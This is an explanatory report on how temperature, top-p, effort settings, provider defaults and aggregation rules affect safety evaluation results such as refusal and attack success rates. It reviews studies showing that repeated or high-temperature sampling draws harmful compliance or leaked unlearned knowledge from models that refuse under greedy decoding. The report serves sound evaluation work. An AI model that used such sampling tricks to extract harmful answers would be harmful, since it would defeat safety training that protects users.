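# Sampling temperature, decoding settings and trial aggregation in AI safety experiments

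## How a model's outputs become a reported rate

Decoding settings control how a large language model turns its internal scores into text. The best known is temperature, which controls how random the text is. These settings matter in AI safety research because many of its experimental findings are rates, such as the share of harmful requests a model complies with, or the share of test runs in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) sabotages its assigned task. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so these rates depend on how the experimenters drew the outputs, how many they drew, which ones they discarded, and how they combined the rest into one number.

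### Tokens, scores and temperature

Language models read and write in tokens, which *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi et al., 2026) defines as the basic units of a model's input and output. In text, a token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

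The conversion follows a standard formula, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out in their comparison of ways to generate text:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, with token a being exp((z_a − z_b)/T) times as likely as token b. Dividing by a low temperature widens these gaps, and dividing by a high one narrows them.

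Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "refuse" with a score of 2 and "comply" with a score of 0. At temperature 1, the odds in favor of refusal are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so "comply" has a probability of 11.9%. At temperature 0.5, the effective gap between the scores doubles to 4 and the odds rise to about 55 to 1. At temperature 2, the gap is only 1 and the odds fall to about 2.7 to 1.

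| Setting | Probability of "refuse" | Probability of "comply" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| T = 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| T = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |

Greedy decoding, which is selected by setting the temperature T to 0, always takes the token with the highest score. The probability of the top token approaches 1 as T approaches 0. The formula divides by T and is therefore undefined at exactly 0, so software handles that setting as a special case and skips the random draw.

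Real refusals are more complicated than this example. A model can decline in many wordings, with different first tokens, and each token it draws changes the scores for all later ones. The example shows how temperature affects a single draw, but only experiments can show whether measured safety rates rise and fall in the same way.

### The other settings

Two further settings shorten the list of candidate tokens before one is drawn. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p as "nucleus sampling", wanted to remove the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are drawn often enough to make a text incoherent. With GPT-2 Large, drawing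 from the full list gave incoherent prose, while searching for the most probable text gave endless repetition. They argued that a fixed k works badly because dozens of words are plausible in some contexts and only one or two in others. Top-p keeps more tokens when many are plausible and fewer when few are.

These cuts interact with temperature, so fixing the temperature alone does not fix the distribution from which tokens are drawn. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that models give, used a temperature of 0.7 for all 4,140 of its outputs and left top-p at each provider's default. The paper lists these defaults as 1.0 for OpenAI and DeepSeek, 0.95 for Google and Anthropic, and 0.9 for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. At a temperature of 0.7, the "comply" token in the example has a probability of 5.4% and "refuse" has 94.6%. A top-p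 of 1.0 or 0.95 keeps both tokens. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only "refuse", provided that the software applies the temperature before the cut, as is common. The two-token example exaggerates the effect.

The token limit is the maximum length of an output. Generation stops there even if the answer is incomplete, so a limit that easily fits a refusal may cut off a long compliant answer.

Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much of this reasoning they do. Providers implement it as a named level, a token budget, or a mode that the user switches on or off. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend treating effort as the primary setting for reasoning models, much as temperature is for ordinary ones, and they note that some OpenAI reasoning models no longer offer a temperature setting.

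A seed is the number from which a computer starts its sequence of pseudo-random draws. The same seed with the same settings should in principle reproduce the same draws. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the seed is random by default, and changing the model or temperature can alter the response even when the seed stays the same. A seed reported in a methods section may also not control the model's sampling. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), each simulated participant had a fixed seed for its stimuli and their order, but the models' sampling had no fixed seed.

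### From request to percentage

Imagine a team that wants to know how often a chat model complies with harmful requests. It writes 100 such requests and sends each one to the model 10 times. Each of the 1,000 outputs is a sample, also called a trial; where the model works as an agent, one complete run counts as one sample. (The word has another meaning in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, UK AISI. There a "sample" is one item of the test set, and the repeats are "epochs".)

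Before sending any requests, the team must choose the temperature, top-p, top-k, token limit and number of samples per prompt, as well as the effort setting for a reasoning model. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) describes one response per prompt as the usual practice in safety testing. Ten samples per prompt is more than usual, but can still miss rare behavior. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 3% of the time, all ten samples will look safe in about 74% of attempts (0.97 to the tenth power).

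Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 outputs are unscorable, 25 because they hit the token limit too early and 15 because a provider's filter blocked them. The team must then decide whether to drop these runs, repeat them, or count them as refusals, a choice it may not have planned for.

The remaining 960 outputs go to a grader, which decides whether each one shows the behavior. The grader may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for stock refusal phrases, or another language model with written criteria. A model used as a grader needs its own temperature and token limit, which can differ from those of the model under test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that models leave unmentioned, ran the seven models under test at temperature 0.7, with top-p 0.95, seed 42 and a limit of 6,000 tokens. It listed separate settings for the auxiliary models in its pipeline, several with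 a temperature of 1.

The grading criteria matter at least as much. Larsen's graders sorted responses into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, one grader rated 5.9% of responses as full compliance and 10.9% as partial. Counting partial compliance as well as full would raise the reported rate from 5.9% to 16.8% for the same transcripts.

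If the imaginary team counts only full compliance, its grader finds 96 cases. The team can also estimate a per-prompt rate, which is the probability that one sample for that prompt shows the behavior under the decoding settings used. A prompt with 3 compliant samples out of 10 has an estimated rate of 30%. Larsen computes a compliance rate for each prompt from 20 responses, five at each of four temperatures, so the result is an average over those temperatures and may differ from the rate at any one of them.

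The last choice is aggregation, the rule that turns 100 prompts' worth of verdicts into one figure. Suppose that the 96 compliant outputs came from 30 prompts, and that 4 of those prompts produced compliance all ten times. The team could then report any of these:

- 10.0%, the share of scorable outputs that comply (96 of 960).
- 9.6%, the mean rate, which is the average of the per-prompt rates, with unscorable runs counted as refusals.
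- 30%, the any-of-10 rate, which is the share of prompts with at least one compliant sample.
- 4%, the all-of-10 rate, which is the share of prompts with nothing but compliant samples.

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things, so a team has to decide on its target quantity, the exact real-world quantity it wants to estimate (statisticians call it the estimand). A company that wants to know what fraction of answers to such requests will be harmful needs something like the mean rate. If it is worried about a persistent user who can ask ten times, the any-of-10 rate is closer to what it needs.

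Much of the literature calls all of these rates "attack success rate". In this report, the term means the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to elicit compliance is judged successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the phrase suggests a share of attacks, but papers usually compute the share of goals, or harmful requests, that an attacker got answered under whatever rule the paper uses to combine attempts.

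### Why the choices are called hidden

A team can run this whole experiment without consciously making most of the choices above, because the software uses a default value for any setting the experimenter doesn't specify. Hugging Face's *Generation*, which documents a widely used library for running open models, and UK AISI's *Options*, which lists the settings of Inspect, together cover the defaults for nearly all of these choices.

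| Choice | If the experimenter supplies nothing |
|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Hugging Face: greedy decoding, unless something switches sampling on; then the values in the model's configuration file or, failing those, 1.0, 1.0 and 50 |
| Token limit | UK AISI: depends on the model |
| Effort setting | UK AISI: depends on the provider and the model |
| Number of samples | UK AISI: one per prompt |
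| Exclusions | UK AISI: any error makes the evaluation fail, with no second attempt at the sample |
| Grader settings | As for any other model: the defaults of whoever serves it |
| Aggregation | UK AISI: the rule that the benchmark's author defined, if there is one |

Default decoding settings can come from several places. NVIDIA's *inference parameters* says that the model provider's values apply when the user gives no temperature, top-p or token limit. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* directs the hosting company's customers to the model's configuration file, which for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct gives a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. In the two-token example, those values remove "comply" because "refuse" alone has a probability of 96.6%, which is above the top-p cutoff. The Hugging Face library's fallback values would instead give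 "comply" a probability of 11.9%, so two teams that leave the same fields blank could measure different things.

Readers also can't infer the temperature, token limit or number of repeats from a benchmark's name. The benchmark's author may set a default number of repeats, such as the three in a sample task in UK AISI's *Task Configuration*, but others can override it. But under UK AISI's *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks*, a set of rules for a shared collection of benchmarks, authors should leave the temperature and token limit, and usually the number of repeats, to whoever runs the test.

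It is hard to measure how often people rely on defaults, but ordinary software offers some evidence. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues ran an automated detector over 692 open-source projects that use language models, and in 304 of them (43.9%) it flagged at least one call with no explicit temperature. A manual check of a subset found that about one in five such alerts was wrong, partly because the detector reads one file at a time and misses a temperature set elsewhere in the project. It also missed about a third of the real cases. The study covered software projects rather than safety papers, so it gives no direct evidence about published research, but it suggests that programmers commonly leave the temperature unset.

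Providers can also change defaults without any edit to the experimenter's code, so the same script may draw from a different distribution than it did a month earlier. The reported percentage doesn't show any of this. A rate of 10% could come from greedy decoding or from temperature 1, and its denominator could include or exclude the 40 missing runs. Readers have to check the methods section or the released code to find out. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature on attack success rates and found that definitions were often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the computation.

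## Choosing a temperature

Safety researchers have not settled on a common temperature. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) lists benchmark papers that used 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0, and many other teams use greedy decoding. Researchers disagree partly because greedy decoding, temperature 1 and the provider's default measure different things, and partly because some experiments find that temperature changes safety results while others find almost no effect.

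### What each setting measures

Greedy decoding comes closest to showing a model's most likely reply. It takes little compute, because one output per prompt is supposed to be enough, and in principle anyone can reproduce the result. It suits a developer who wants to check that a software update has not changed a model's behavior.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step without looking ahead, so it doesn't always produce the most likely reply. Suppose a reply opens with "Sorry" 55% of the time and with "Sure" 45% of the time. "Sorry" leads to one refusal in 60% of cases and to a differently worded one in 40%, while "Sure" leads to the same compliant answer in 90% of cases. Greedy decoding always returns the more common refusal, which has a probability of 33%, even though the compliant answer is more likely, at 40.5%.

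Temperature 1 leaves the model's scores unchanged. Training adjusts those scores so that the probabilities computed from them at temperature 1 fit the training data, so people call the result the model's own distribution. Temperature 1 suits experiments that measure what a model tends to do or that compare models, because no provider's choice of temperature affects the result. The experimenter also has to turn off top-p and top-k, which would otherwise trim the distribution, and draw many samples per prompt.

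Testing a model at its deployed default temperature shows how it behaves for users. If a company wants to predict how many harmful answers its chatbot will give next month, it should test the chatbot with the settings it ships. But defaults differ between providers, so comparing two models at their defaults mixes differences between the models with differences between the settings. For reasoning models without a temperature setting, the default is the only choice.

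An attacker who runs an open model can choose any temperature. The relevant rate is therefore the highest one across all the settings available to the attacker, and a test at a single temperature gives only a lower bound on it.

### How the mean can hide the effect

Many papers judge the effect of temperature by comparing mean rates, which can stay constant while the model's behavior changes on every prompt. For example, the two-token model from earlier, which can reply only "refuse" or "comply", might receive 100 prompts. "Refuse" scores 2 points higher than "comply" on 50 of them, and "comply" scores 2 points higher on the other 50.

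| Temperature | Compliance where "refuse" leads | Compliance where "comply" leads | Mean rate | Prompts with mixed verdicts in 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 50% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 50% | 47.0% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 50% | 79.0% |

Compliance rises on half of the prompts and falls by an equal amount on the other half, so the mean stays the same. A team that reported only the mean would conclude that temperature has no effect, even though almost half the prompts give mixed verdicts within five samples at temperature 1.

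The cancellation is exact because the two halves mirror each other, and real test sets are rarely so balanced. If 90 prompts leaned to refusal by 2 points and 10 leaned to compliance by 2, the mean compliance rate would rise from 10% under greedy decoding to 19.5% at temperature 1. If the 90 leaned to refusal by 8 points instead, the model would still refuse them almost every time, but it would also refuse the other 10 some of the time, so the mean would fall to 8.8%. The same change of temperature can therefore raise the mean, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how many prompts lean each way and by how much.

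### Refusals between temperature 0 and 1

Larsen provides the most detailed evidence on individual prompts. The figures here come from the October 2026 version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions. Larsen tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385). Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. Top-p and top-k were off. A grader model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave each response one of Larsen's three labels, which range from refusal to full compliance.

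The table gives the share of prompts whose label changed at least once across the five seeds, with the temperature held fixed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average over the four models rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Much of the increase occurs by temperature 0.3 (nearly all of it for Qwen 3 8B), so a low temperature is not a close substitute for greedy decoding.

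Some labels changed even under greedy decoding (temperature 0), for two reasons unrelated to temperature. First, the software did not always reproduce the same text. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses across all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Second, the grader was also sampling, so it sometimes gave different labels to identical text. This alone explains the changes for at least 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 prompts whose labels changed at temperature 0. Some of the changes at higher temperatures presumably have the same causes, so the increase from top to bottom in the table is better evidence about temperature than any single row.

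The effect is statistically clear but small. For each prompt, Larsen computed the share of samples that agreed with the most common label and tested whether this share depended on the temperature. The average fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Kendall's W, which would be 1 if every prompt ranked the four temperatures in the same order and 0 if the prompts had no common order, was 0.038. The effect is probably small mainly because most prompts are not close calls. For each model, more than 70% of the prompts received the same label in all 20 samples.

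The unstable prompts also cluster by subject. Larsen classed 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material as unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 samples agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. The categories are rough because a keyword search assigned them, but the results suggest that a benchmark without copyright requests would show a much weaker effect of temperature, and that much of the instability concerns requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Using three labels also contributes to the instability. An average of 24.9% of prompts changed label across all 20 samples, but this fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

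Although labels were least stable at temperature 1, full compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that sampling at a high temperature makes text less coherent, so some answers fail to engage with the harmful request. This is plausible for small models, but he did not test it. The example with 90 firm refusals offers another explanation, because the mean in such a set falls as the few compliant prompts begin to produce refusals. Some full compliance may also have turned into partial compliance, which is labeled separately. Larsen's overall figures can't separate these possibilities, and the apparent gain in safety would come from incoherent text only if his explanation is correct.

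For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often a single sample agrees with the majority label of all five samples at the same temperature. This analysis used a different grader, Llama 3.1 70B. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. When he pooled all four temperatures and compared single samples with the majority label of all 20, agreement was 92.5%. These figures are somewhat inflated because each sample counts toward the majority it is compared with.

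Larsen concludes that one sample is enough under greedy decoding. The 98.7% figure supports this only in a narrow sense, because it compares greedy outputs with other greedy outputs. Repeating a greedy test gives nearly the same verdict, but that verdict may not match what users see at temperature 0.7 or 1.

### Other models, other temperatures

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), a larger study, also found a fairly steady mean but unstable results on individual prompts. It varied temperature together with quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The study tested nine models from six families at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 161 configurations and about 322,000 responses. A panel of six models graded the responses.

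Prasad and Pal found that quantization usually did little harm. The strongest compression, to 4 bits, left attack success unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, initially the least safe model, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mattered more, but mainly for stability. In vulnerable models, the measure of how often decisions changed rose sharply, reaching 53.0% at temperature 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. Prasad and Pal therefore advise anyone who makes safety claims at a raised temperature to report stability over several samples as well as the average.

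Fraser's team found that models fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B always had a higher average harmfulness score at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but saw no discernible difference in models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned both of these small open models on ordinary instruction data that excluded safety questions. They trained five versions of each combination of model and dataset, changing only the random seed, and tested them on the 440 unsafe instructions of SORRY-Bench.

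Even the Llama result depends on averaging. The ranges of scores at the two temperatures overlapped a lot, so a team that had trained only one version might have reached the opposite conclusion. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four epochs (passes through the data) on the same dataset scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the training seed. Noise of that size can easily hide a modest effect of temperature or produce a false one.

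The two settings also differed less than their temperatures suggest. The runs at 0.7 used min-p sampling, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, here a tenth. In the two-token example at temperature 0.7, "comply" is 5.7% as likely as "refuse". If the software applies the temperature first, as is common, min-p removes "comply" and the model refuses every time, as it does under greedy decoding. A longer test without min-p might have shown a larger effect, perhaps in the Mistral models as well.

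In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) went up to temperature 2, where the effect is easier to see. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks and compared the greedy responses with ten sampled responses per prompt. When a model refused under greedy decoding, a sample at temperature 2 was still a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time on average. This rate ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench.

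The ten samples also show that some prompts lose their refusals more often than others. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal, about 57% would lose it at least once in ten samples. But only 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model, produced a coherent answer other than a refusal. Incoherent outputs explain part of the gap, because they count as lost refusals but not as coherent answers. The rest of the gap suggests that a minority of weakly refused prompts accounts for most of the change, which fits what Larsen saw at lower temperatures.

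Some of these lost refusals are improvements, because the benchmarks include 1,350 prompts that a model should answer. Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples for those prompts were harmful. The danger from high temperatures therefore seems to come mostly from models answering prompts they would otherwise refuse, and much less from harmless answers becoming harmful.

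Refusals that rely on a stock opening can give way when sampling picks a few unlikely tokens at the start. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful JailbreakBench requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of its samples on refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase.

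### What greedy tests miss

A model can score perfectly under greedy decoding and still fail in a fraction of its samples. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) made this argument formally in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, mainly about unlearning. Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a trained model. Developers usually check the result by asking the model about that knowledge and reading its greedy answers.

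Scholten's team replaced the single answer with many sampled ones and computed an upper limit on the probability that the next sample would reveal the information. They used the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to put a confidence bound on a proportion. If none of 1,024 samples reveals the information, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3%.

They applied this to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone. With sampling, the upper limit on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The upper limit is higher than the estimate, so the model may have leaked in fewer than 10% of samples on some of those questions. But it did give correct answers when sampled, which refutes the claim that the knowledge was gone.

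The same team then tested Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on requests for the 100 harmful behaviors in JailbreakBench. They sampled 1,024 responses to each request they examined in detail, and the average toxicity was consistently higher than that of the greedy response. Across the full benchmark, they compared greedy results with upper limits, which makes the gap look larger than a comparison with sampled averages would.

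Greedy decoding doesn't always give too low a figure, though. Scholten and colleagues found that the sampled average matched the greedy score for two unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. However, some samples revealed much more than the average, and the greedy score didn't show this spread. Scholten and colleagues also found pairs of methods with identical greedy scores on a question but clearly different sampled distributions.

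Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, extended the argument to users who ask repeatedly. Their measure is the expected leakage of the worst of k samples. When the grader gives only yes or no, this equals the probability that at least one of the k samples leaks. To estimate it, they draw n samples for a prompt, count the c samples that leak, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no leak. If 10 of 200 samples leak, a single sample reveals the information 5% of the time, but a group of 16 does so about 57% of the time.

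The team drew 200 samples per prompt on three unlearning benchmarks, with temperatures and top-p values between 0 and 1. The table shows part of their results for TOFU at temperature 1 and top-p 1. A grader model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. "Retrained" means a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten.

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
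|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO, an unlearning method | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, another such method | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff, the team's own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues read these rising curves as evidence that existing methods only create an illusion of forgetting. That conclusion is too strong, because the retrained model was trained without the forgotten data and the grader still marked at least one of its 128 samples correct on 62.2% of the questions, probably because of lucky guesses and lenient grading. A better sign of remaining knowledge is how far a model scores above the retrained model. For NPO, this gap grows from 3.7 points with one sample to 12.3 points with 128. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model throughout, so its rising curve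 alone is not evidence of remaining knowledge.

Top-p also mattered a lot in this experiment. Leakage on TOFU hardly rose as the team drew more samples with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, but it did rise with a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 1. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so sampling is almost greedy at any temperature.

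On almost all the benchmarks, the methods ranked in the same order under greedy decoding and sampling. A greedy test may therefore often be enough to tell which of two methods forgets more, even if both leak more than the test shows. One exception is LoUK, which leaked less than BLUR-NPO in single samples (4.9% against 10.9%) but more in groups of 128 (60.2% against 55.2%).

Repeating a request can expose failures without an unusually high temperature. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes sending a model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, at the standard temperature and with no special attack prompt. Every request received at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, which a keyword grader counts as a success. The author's informal reading was that about 42% of the requests produced a real success. Even by that lower estimate, a single refusal was poor evidence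 that the model would keep refusing.

### Why some studies find no effect

However, other work has found that temperature makes no systematic difference to attack success. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a replication with 100 harmful requests and 49 decoding configurations, and found that the average success rate of a single attempt was mostly flat across temperatures, except at the highest ones. Fraser's team noted that in earlier work the choice between greedy and sampled decoding had mattered less than factors such as the system prompt and the wording of the request, but they called for more research.

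The flat average is a real result, and it is enough for a company that only needs the expected share of harmful answers. If that share is the same at temperatures 0.3 and 1, the choice between them does not affect the company's estimate. But the model may still behave differently at the two temperatures. Chouldechova's team estimated a success probability for each request and found that these probabilities spread out greatly as the temperature rose, although their average barely moved. We would expect this from the example with 50 prompts on each side, and Prasad and Pal's results show the same pattern.

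Most of the apparent conflict between studies comes from comparing different quantities. Studies that report a strong effect of temperature mostly measure individual prompts or the worst of several samples, while those that report little effect measure the mean. Where the means differ, as in Fraser's two families of models, the likely causes are the mix of firm and weak refusals, the top-p or min-p cutoff, and the range of temperatures. Howard's finding that refusals are lost at temperature 2 is weak evidence about a chatbot that runs at 0.7. Graders may also disagree about incoherent text, with one counting it as a refusal and another as a success.

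No study has yet varied all of these factors together. A decisive experiment would run the same prompts at several temperatures with top-p at 1, draw enough samples to estimate each per-prompt rate, and label incoherent outputs separately. If the explanation above is right, the mean should rise with temperature in models with many weak refusals and stay level or fall in models with firm refusals. In both, per-prompt rates near 0% or 100% should move toward the middle. If the mean also rose in models with only firm refusals, something other than the mix of prompts would have to be contributing to the rise.

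Until someone runs that experiment, a team that can test only one temperature should choose it based on the claim it wants to make. The deployed default suits claims about what users experience, and temperature 1 without truncation suits claims about the model itself. Greedy decoding is reasonable for comparing versions of one model, but finding no failures with it is little evidence that the model never fails.

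## Finding out which settings were actually applied

A hosted model may not use the temperature a team has chosen. The provider may apply the value, reject the request, or accept the request but use its own default. A rejection is easy to notice, but in the other two cases the team gets an ordinary answer whose text doesn't reveal which settings produced it.

### Models without a temperature setting

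In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested how far models can count. They wanted to use greedy decoding throughout, but 33 of their 205 models offered no temperature control. Of these, 27 were from OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family, which reject the parameter, five were Anthropic models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and one was a Google model. Another 25 models did not accept a seed.

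The 33 models are only 16% of the list, but the list includes many older and smaller models. Dai and Fan kept the 33 in their study because excluding OpenAI's reasoning models would have removed many frontier models. A safety team that insists on temperature 0 would have to exclude those models too.

According to Anthropic's migration guide, a request to Claude Opus 5 with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an HTTP 400 (bad request) error, as it already did on Opus 4.7. Most of Anthropic's software libraries still define these fields, so a program can pass its automatic checks and fail only when the request reaches Anthropic. The Python library raises an error itself from version 1.0.

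In late 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* still allowed other temperatures but strongly recommended the default of 1.0. It warned that lower values could cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. Google Cloud gave the same advice. A test of Gemini 3 at temperature 0 could therefore measure a malfunction that few users would encounter.

On July 21, 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k. Its interface ignores all three starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Google has announced that future generations will return an error. *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* still tells developers to remove them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a custom temperature has no effect on that model, but a custom frequency or presence penalty, which discourages repeated tokens, causes an error. A team therefore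 has to check each setting separately.

Google suggests that developers who want more predictable output use a system instruction with explicit rules. This may make the answers more uniform. But in a safety test the system instruction is part of the experimental condition, so adding one to replace a temperature setting would change what the test measures.

If a paper reports "temperature 0" for Gemini 3.6 Flash, that is the setting the team requested, but the model ran with Google's own decoding configuration. Experiments that vary temperature, like Larsen's on refusals, now need open models or older hosted ones.

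### The same request through an intermediary

Many teams reach several providers through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which translates a common request format into each provider's own. OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Claude Opus 4.7, so a request for temperature 0 that fails on Anthropic's interface succeeds on OpenRouter's. A team that switched to OpenRouter to get rid of the error could easily report a temperature that was never applied.

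| Model and route | Result of requesting temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family, as audited by Dai and Fan | Error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 5, directly from Anthropic | Error |
| Claude Opus 4.7, through OpenRouter | Normal answer, setting ignored |
| Gemini 3 Pro, directly from Google | Accepted, against Google's advice |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, directly from Google | Normal answer, setting ignored |

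Dai and Fan list Claude Opus 5 as a model that accepts a temperature and ignores it, whereas Anthropic's guide describes an error. Both could be right if Dai and Fan's requests went through an intermediary.

Effort settings can get lost in the same way. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own `reasoning.effort` field on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Anyone who used that field to compare low and high effort before then was running the same condition twice, and would have found no effect even if effort mattered. Translating a request between API formats can also change a setting. When Gemini 3 Pro launched without a medium level, Google's layer for OpenAI-style requests turned medium effort into high. A comparison of OpenAI and Google models "at medium effort" through that layer would have given the Google model a higher setting.

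### Effort as an unreported setting

Without temperature, effort is the main control left on many of these models, and its default varies by model. The default values for Gemini 4 come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and the value for Opus 5.5 comes from Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The others come from the two companies' guides already mentioned.

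| Model | Effort if the request doesn't specify it |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Medium |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon | High |

Suppose a team writes a test for Claude Opus 4.8 and leaves out every reasoning setting, so the model answers without reasoning. When the team changes the model name to Opus 5, the same code runs with reasoning on, at high effort. Changing it to Opus 5.5 lowers the effort to medium. If the refusal rate shifts between versions, the team can't tell whether the new model or the new default caused it.

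Setting the effort level explicitly helps, but the same level can mean a different amount of reasoning on another model. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and it expects Opus 5.5 to reason more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the two highest. Opus 5.5 also can't run without reasoning, so no-reasoning results from Opus 5 have no equivalent on Opus 5.5. The token limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a limit that was high enough for Opus 5 may cut off Opus 5.5's output.

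The average number of reasoning tokens is therefore worth reporting next to the name of the level. It shows how much the model reasoned, at least where the provider counts those tokens consistently.

The effect of reasoning depends heavily on the task. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in how far they could count was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. In a different task, 13 models compared in the same way had to track objects that swapped places. Reasoning raised the length they could handle in 12 of the 13, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. Neither experiment compared levels of reasoning or measured safety, but the results show that a team can't assume the effect of a changed default is small, or guess it from another task.

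### Why outputs vary at temperature 0

Even when a provider applies temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different text because the model's token scores vary slightly from run to run. Computers round when they add, so the scores depend slightly on the order in which numbers are added, and that order can change between runs.

A computer stores each number with limited digits and rounds as it goes, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps three significant digits, for example, adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Models often run in bfloat16, a format of roughly this precision in which neighboring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

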